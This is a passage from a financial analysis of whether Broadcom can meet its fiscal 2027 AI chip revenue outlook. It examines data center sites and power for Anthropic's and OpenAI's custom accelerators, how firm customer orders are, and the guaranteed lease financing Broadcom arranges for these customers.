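The River Bend date comes from Parekh's *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (2026). NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Cipher recorded its first lease revenue from AI computing in the third quarter. Cipher also leases space to Amazon, so this revenue doesn't prove that Barber Lake is running. The location of Meridian Arc follows from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which lists New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana as the reported destinations of the first TPUs.

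These five sites mostly serve Anthropic's first gigawatt of Ironwood chips, which Tan expected it to deploy in 2026. Lake Mariner's third building and River Bend, which total 413 megawatts, will not open until 2027. To reach a gigawatt on time, the five sites would need all of the remaining 1,015 megawatts running by the end of 2026. Anthropic may also be using Ironwood chips in Google's own data centers, which would make Tan's date easier to meet.

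#### Anthropic's 5 gigawatts

After the first gigawatt, the five sites have room for about 430 megawatts of TPU 8i chips. Anthropic has also leased 401 megawatts in Hawesville, Kentucky. ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026) reports that the first phase should open in the second half of 2027. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a TeraWulf filing that schedules delivery across 2027 and 2028. Even if all of Hawesville opened in 2027 and held only TPUs, the named sites would have room for little more than 0.8 gigawatts of the 5.

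Google probably has sites for much of the rest, since Anthropic also rents computing power from it. But Anthropic's own announcement was less definite than Tan's forecast. In April, Anthropic (2026) said it expected "multiple gigawatts" of new TPU capacity to come online "starting in 2027," which does not commit it to 5 gigawatts that year.

Anthropic has contracted for 15 gigawatts of chips of all kinds, but only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of that is at specific sites, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). Some of those sites don't use Broadcom's chips. The largest one now running, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of Amazon's Trainium accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026).

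Parekh cites a projection by the construction newsletter Measured AI that Anthropic's total capacity will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027. That increase of 4.5 gigawatts covers all types of chips, but it is less than the 5 gigawatts Tan expects from TPUs alone. New Carlisle should account for about 0.9 gigawatts of the increase, which leaves at most 3.6 for TPUs. Measured AI and Tan may count gigawatts differently, but the projection suggests that more than a quarter of Tan's 5 gigawatts will not be running by the end of 2027.

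Newer projects are unlikely to close the gap in time. At the end of November, the government of Queensland, Australia, told a local council to delay its decision on a 1.44-gigawatt campus for Anthropic for 60 business days while the state finished its rules for data centers (Voltgrid News, *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre*, 2026). Constantin's *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (2026) values the project at A$32 billion. In August, Anthropic was still in talks over a 2,842-acre campus in Central Texas (Axios, *Anthropic considers Texas data center expansion*, 2026). Given the lead times in the table, neither campus could take many chips before 2028.

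#### OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts

Tan named no sites for OpenAI's Jalapeño chips. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, the obvious candidate, has 824 megawatts of IT power. That capacity cannot count toward Broadcom's total unless OpenAI replaces the Nvidia B300 GPUs that Epoch AI lists there.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects are running late, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026). Small sites can fill a gap, but housing the whole program in them would be awkward. OpenAI would need 52 sites of 25 megawatts each for Jalapeño, and Anthropic would need 200 for its 5 gigawatts. Small sites work better for inference than for training one large model, because operators can divide inference among many locations. This makes them more useful for the TPU 8i and Jalapeño, which both suit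 inference.

### Shipped chips and working chips

Broadcom generally records a sale when control of the product passes to the buyer, usually at shipment. If it then takes three months to build the chip into a rack, install the rack and test it, an XPU that ships in October 2027 doesn't need a powered building until January 2028. A site that opens shortly after fiscal 2027 ends can therefore still house chips counted in that year's revenue.

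CRN quotes Tan as saying with confidence that Broadcom "will ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors" in two years, even if customers have not installed all their planned hardware by then. StatementDog's transcript has "won't ship", but CRN's version makes more sense because Tan had just given annual forecasts that add up to about $350 billion.

Lenders are releasing the $34.5 billion for Anthropic's first gigawatt in about 16 stages, as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027, which suggests that almost a third of the racks will arrive later. Yet Tan said Broadcom would speed up Ironwood shipments to Anthropic in the quarter that ended on 1 November 2026. Broadcom may therefore have recorded the revenue for some of these chips many months before Anthropic can use them.

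A delay affects Broadcom when the customer places or confirms its next orders. Suppose 1 gigawatt of sites, enough for $15 billion to $20 billion of Broadcom's chips, opens three months late. The customer stores those chips for a quarter. If its later sites open on time, it can install the stored chips along with the new ones, and Broadcom loses no revenue. But if every later site also opens three months late, the customer can skip a quarter's deliveries without leaving any space empty. Broadcom would then lose up to $20 billion of revenue in that fiscal year, even if the customer eventually bought everything.

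Given Broadcom's lead times, a customer that learns in early 2027 of a delay could still change its orders for late summer and autumn, when shipments should be heaviest. Stored chips lose value as newer ones appear, so a customer might prefer to wait for the next generation. Each customer's freedom to postpone depends on its contract.

Customers have a strong reason to avoid this. Parekh reports an estimate that Anthropic could earn an extra $1.3 billion or more if River Bend opened one month early and served only paying users. Leasing the chips there might cost Anthropic about $200 million a month. In *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, Vaughan describes Anthropic pressing its partners to finish sooner for this reason.

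### Whether enough power will arrive by 2027

Anthropic can afford to pay far more for electricity than most buyers. One analyst cited by Parekh estimates that a leading AI company could pay $12,791 per megawatt-hour and still earn a return, compared with a typical wholesale price of about $50. Anthropic can therefore use expensive or inefficient equipment if that equipment arrives sooner.

Better Data Center Project estimates that on-site gas will provide about 2.5 gigawatts of Anthropic's contracted power. Engines and simple-cycle turbines, which don't reuse their exhaust heat, make up 80% of this capacity. They burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a modern power station, but developers can install them in smaller units. Stan (2026) says in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* that Anthropic took over another company's orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators,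 which probably moved it up the queue.

The generators cost about $2 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so generators add little to the total. With the usual overhead for cooling, 1.7 gigawatts of generation could run about 1.3 gigawatts of computing equipment, if no generators are kept spare to cover repairs.

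Data centers can also get grid power sooner if they agree to use less when demand peaks. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that the existing American power system could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. The estimate covers generating capacity, but a site would still need a strong enough local connection.

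Batteries could keep the computers running during those hours. River Bend, which draws 330 megawatts in all, would need 1,320 megawatt-hours of storage to run without grid power for four hours. The batteries would have to recharge afterward, so they help with short peaks but cannot replace a missing power station.

Faster construction also helps. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, says its prefabricated units halve the usual installation time, according to Parekh. Bitcoin miners have given AI companies access to sites with existing grid connections. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that developers built some of the largest AI data centers on empty land in less than two years.

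Construction delays are the best evidence to the contrary. SynMax, a satellite-analysis company, found that nearly 40% of American data-center projects due in 2026 were more than three months late. Random Chaos' *Satellite imagery shows 40% of US AI data centers will miss 2026* (2026), a summary of an Ars Technica article, says the delayed projects included sites linked to OpenAI, and that builders were short of electricians and pipe fitters. Money and extra generators cannot quickly fix that shortage. In September, Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) described growing local opposition and problems with power and equipment.

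A three-month delay would have a limited effect on fiscal 2027 sales, because Broadcom ships the chips before customers install them. The $115 billion outlook probably corresponds to only 6 to 8 gigawatts. Anthropic might have room for 3 to 3.6 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027, and Google and the two unnamed customers might together have room for about 3. If OpenAI found room for half of its 1.3 gigawatts, the total would be around 7. By these rough estimates, customers have enough sites for $100 billion of chips, but $115 billion would leave little room for further delays.

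Fiscal 2028 looks harder because customers plan to add about 20 gigawatts for that year, more than the combined IT power of the 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks.

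## Customers' orders, their financing, and who bears a loss

A customer with a finished data center still has to pay for the chips. If it delays, Broadcom must still meet its own purchase commitments, which totaled $128.1 billion in May. Broadcom has sought matching long-term commitments from its customers. But Anthropic and OpenAI cannot fund their plans from current cash flow, so Broadcom helps them find lenders and takes on much of the lenders' risk.

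### How firm the orders are

Broadcom booked more than $30 billion of AI orders in the quarter that ended on 3 May and shipped $10.8 billion of AI products. Four such quarters of orders would add up to $120 billion, slightly more than the outlook for fiscal 2027. However, some of the orders are for later years, and one quarter may not be typical.

Harlan Sur asked in June whether AI orders for delivery by the end of fiscal 2027 totaled $200 billion or more. In MarketBeat's transcript, Tan did not confirm that figure but repeated forecasts that added up to at least $137 billion for the same period.

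The customers have made different kinds of commitment:

| Customer | What it has agreed to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Long-term agreement through 2031, with a "very substantial" dollar commitment | No published amount, and Google also uses other suppliers |
| Anthropic | Access to 5 GW of TPUs, beginning in 2027 | Needs outside financing |
| OpenAI | Contractual commitment for 1.3 GW in 2027, part of a plan for 10 GW by 2029 | Needs outside financing |
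| Meta | Order for the first 1 GW of a planned 3 GW | Delivery starts only in the second half of 2027 |
| Two unnamed customers | $6 billion of purchase orders | Small compared with the outlook |

A commitment in dollars protects Broadcom's total sales to Google, but it doesn't necessarily fix which chips Google buys or when. Google could therefore cut its 2027 order for one TPU model, as Ming-Chi Kuo reported, without breaking the agreement.

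Broadcom warns in its May filing that customers may cancel, reduce or delay orders, for example because they cannot raise enough capital. Some agree to buy a set quantity and then buy less than Broadcom expects, and the agreed prices often still apply. Broadcom also warns that its largest AI customers have pressed for new terms, such as leasing XPUs or having Broadcom buy complete racks and lease them out.

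The filing also reports firmly committed sales still to be delivered, a stricter measure than bookings. These totaled $164.6 billion on 3 May, including the long-term contract for custom accelerators that Broadcom signed that quarter. The total excludes contracts that customers can end at will and those that originally ran for a year or less. Broadcom expected to deliver about 30% of it, or $49 billion, within 12 months.

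Customers' firm commitments of $164.6 billion exceed the $128.1 billion of parts Broadcom had promised to buy, but they include software. If Broadcom's gross margin were 50%, those parts would go into about $256 billion of products, and customers would have committed to less than two-thirds of that. The share would be higher if the $128.1 billion included complete racks, which Broadcom would resell at a lower margin.

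Broadcom can probably cut some of its other purchases if customers delay. It reports that it buys substantially all its outside manufacturing through purchase orders with no minimum quantities. This arrangement also weakens its claim on supply, because the manufacturers generally make no long-term capacity commitments to it.

#### Dependence on a few buyers

Broadcom's five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of its revenue in the six months to 3 May. That share will probably rise. If software and other chips keep bringing in about $13 billion a quarter, AI products will make up almost 70% of revenue in fiscal 2027, and most of them will go to six customers.

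Tan said in September that Broadcom was arranging financing for only two of the six customers, and that the other four could pay without help. The two are Anthropic and OpenAI, which account for 6.3 of the roughly 10 gigawatts planned for 2027 and about 15 of the 20 planned for 2028.

### How the financing works

In June, Apollo (2026) and Broadcom announced the AI XPV Platform, which they set up with the investment firm Blackstone. Apollo is also an investment firm. The platform aims to finance more than 20 gigawatts of Broadcom-based computing through 2028 for AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its first deal provided $35 billion for Anthropic's first gigawatt of TPUs, and works as follows:

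1. A special-purpose vehicle, a company created only for this deal, raises money from lenders and a small amount from its owner.
2. The vehicle buys racks of TPUs, taking over purchase agreements that Broadcom had arranged.
3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years and runs them at Fluidstack's sites.
4. The vehicle uses Anthropic's rent to repay the lenders.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle can sell the racks. Broadcom covers any remaining shortfall on the safest part of the debt.

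董, relaying a Bloomberg report, gives the amounts and interest rates:

| Source of money | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom cover a shortfall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes, sold to banks | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 notes, sold to insurers and other institutions | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity from Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo | $0.8 billion | None; the owner keeps what is left | No |

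李, in *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, relays a Financial Times report describing the same structure. It puts the A1 notes at $0.6 billion, which must be an error because the parts would then total far less than $35 billion.

Broadcom's support makes the loan much cheaper. If the A2 notes had paid 8.5%, like the B notes, the interest on them would initially have been $660 million a year higher. Part of that difference reflects the fact that the B lenders are repaid after the others, and the rest is roughly what Broadcom's credit saves Anthropic.

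#### What Broadcom could owe

On the September call, Jack Adair of Melius Research put Broadcom's maximum exposure in this deal at about $29 billion. Broadcom's filing confirms the figure and describes a "backstop" of the customer's lease payments. The backstop grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as the customer pays. Its maximum is slightly below the $30 billion of guaranteed notes, probably because Anthropic will have paid some rent before the last racks arrive.

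Tom O'Malley of Barclays asked Tan in June whether Broadcom was backstopping its deal with Anthropic. Tan replied that "it wasn't backstop in that sense" and that Broadcom was supplying the computing capacity. He was describing the April supply agreement, but only days after he spoke, Broadcom signed an agreement that it calls a backstop.

Amie Thuener, the chief financial officer, told analysts in September that Broadcom might offer "modest residual value guarantees" where necessary, and that it considered them low risk. The guarantee in the first deal is not modest, since Broadcom could owe more than 80% of the amount financed. Broadcom could afford the $29 billion payment, which is a little more than two quarters of free cash flow at the August rate.

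### A residual value guarantee in numbers

A residual value guarantee is a promise to cover part of the loss if financed equipment is later worth less than agreed. In the Anthropic deal, the guarantee takes effect when the customer fails to pay, so it also works as a guarantee of the rent.

Suppose a vehicle buys $100 million of racks with $85 million of guaranteed debt, $13 million of unguaranteed debt and $2 million from its owner, about the same proportions as in the first deal. The rent repays a fifth of each debt every year. If the customer stops paying after two years, the vehicle still owes $51 million to the guaranteed lenders and about $8 million to the others. If the racks then sell for less than $51 million, Broadcom pays the difference. This example leaves out interest and selling costs.

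| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Guaranteed lenders lose | Unguaranteed lenders lose | Owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $11 million |
| $55 million | Nothing | Nothing | $4 million | Nothing |
| $30 million | $21 million | Nothing | $8 million | Nothing |
| $10 million | $41 million | Nothing | $8 million | Nothing |

For the $35 billion deal, the case in the third row would cost Broadcom about $7.4 billion. The guaranteed lenders would lose money only if Broadcom also could not pay.

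The sale price is most likely to be low when the guarantee is needed. Anthropic would probably default only if demand for AI had fallen or a competitor had taken its customers. In a general slump, other companies would be selling accelerators too, and TPUs have fewer potential buyers than GPUs. Broadcom would also be losing new orders while its suppliers still expected payment.

Broadcom can limit its losses by taking over the lease and looking for another user, instead of having the racks sold. Its exposure also falls with every payment, so an early default would cost it much more than a late one.

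### The second deal

On 26 October, a group of lenders announced a larger transaction for Anthropic. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), a new vehicle will buy XPUs and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries will start in 2027. The three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the equipment. Blackstone is providing the committed part of the second-lien debt, which ranks behind it.

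Broadcom guarantees an amount equal to the first-lien debt. If that debt is 85% of the total, as in the first deal, the new guarantee would be about $54 billion. Broadcom's maximum exposure across both deals would then be around $83 billion, equal to six quarters of its free cash flow, though the two guarantees may not peak at the same time.

The deal is good evidence for the 2027 forecast because the $63 billion is committed and equals more than half of the $115 billion outlook. At $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, the $63 billion would buy Broadcom's products for 3 to 4 gigawatts. But some of those products may ship after the fiscal year ends.

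The exhibits to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, point to another form of support. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion through Broadcom notes to pay its chip rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe almost $65 billion.

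Rijo's description implies Broadcom is the lender. If so, Broadcom has gone further than Thuener suggested in September, when she said outside partners would fund the assets "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves."

### Whether the financing is circular

Critics call a deal circular when a supplier funds a customer's purchases of its own products. The supplier reports strong sales but depends on the customer to repay it. In *Broadcom*, the investment blogger techstock01 made this charge against the platform and compared it to Nvidia's dealings with the cloud company CoreWeave. The blogger acknowledged that Apollo and Blackstone provide the loans, but objected to Broadcom's guarantee. Campbell and Pau's *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* also presents the venture as a way to increase sales.

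Broadcom says the demand already exists. In StatementDog's transcript, Thuener says the platform helps "where demand is already locked in." Tan compared Anthropic and OpenAI to two geniuses in a remote place who need money for college. He said each gigawatt could bring them $30 billion in revenue a year.

Both sides are partly right. Customers want more chips than Broadcom can supply, so the financing has not created the demand. But Tan acknowledged in June that these companies "otherwise might have difficulty getting access" to Broadcom's technology. Without the financing, they would presumably buy fewer chips or buy them later.

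In the first deal, outside investors supply the cash and Broadcom takes back only the risk. The $42 billion of notes would be closer to circular financing. The vehicle would pay Broadcom for the chips with its lenders' money, Broadcom would later lend Anthropic money for rent, and the vehicle would use that rent to repay its lenders.

The financing helps Broadcom reach its 2027 target because Broadcom usually records the sale at shipment, while Anthropic pays rent over several years. If Anthropic defaulted in 2029, Broadcom would bear the loss then, and its reported revenue for fiscal 2027 would not change.

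#### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI can pay

The first deal gives a rough idea of the rent. Repaying $34.5 billion of debt over five years at an average rate of 6% costs about $8.2 billion a year for 1 gigawatt. That is little more than a quarter of the $30 billion Tan mentioned, which leaves money for power, buildings and staff. But his figure depends on paying users keeping the chips busy, and AI developers also need capacity for training.

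At that rate, Anthropic would pay about $49 billion a year for the 6 gigawatts that Tan expects it to deploy by the end of 2027. Its share sale in November makes this easier to believe. The Associated Press reported that the base offering was worth about $81 billion, which would cover 20 months' rent if all the money went to the company. Anthropic can also sell more shares while investors remain willing. According to Fortune, the shares fell below the offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by 4 December, so share sales are a large but unreliable source of money.

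Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of computing and would still have to pay for it if its customers left, which they can do at any time.

OpenAI's position is weaker. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to The Wall Street Journal. Two months is a short period, and OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Its third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier to $10 billion, but The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

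OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would cost about $11 billion a year at the same rent, which a company of its size could probably finance. Adding the 5 gigawatts planned for 2028 would raise that to about $52 billion, slightly more than its current revenue. The $35 billion and $63 billion deals are both for Anthropic, so neither pays for OpenAI's chips.

At $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's order for 2027 is worth between $20 billion and $26 billion to Broadcom. If OpenAI postponed half of it and the rest of the $115 billion outlook did not change, AI revenue would still exceed $100 billion. If OpenAI postponed the whole order, AI revenue could fall to between $89 billion and $95 billion. Broadcom could make up some of the difference by using the wafers and memory for TPUs, but only if OpenAI gave notice before TSMC started making OpenAI's chips.
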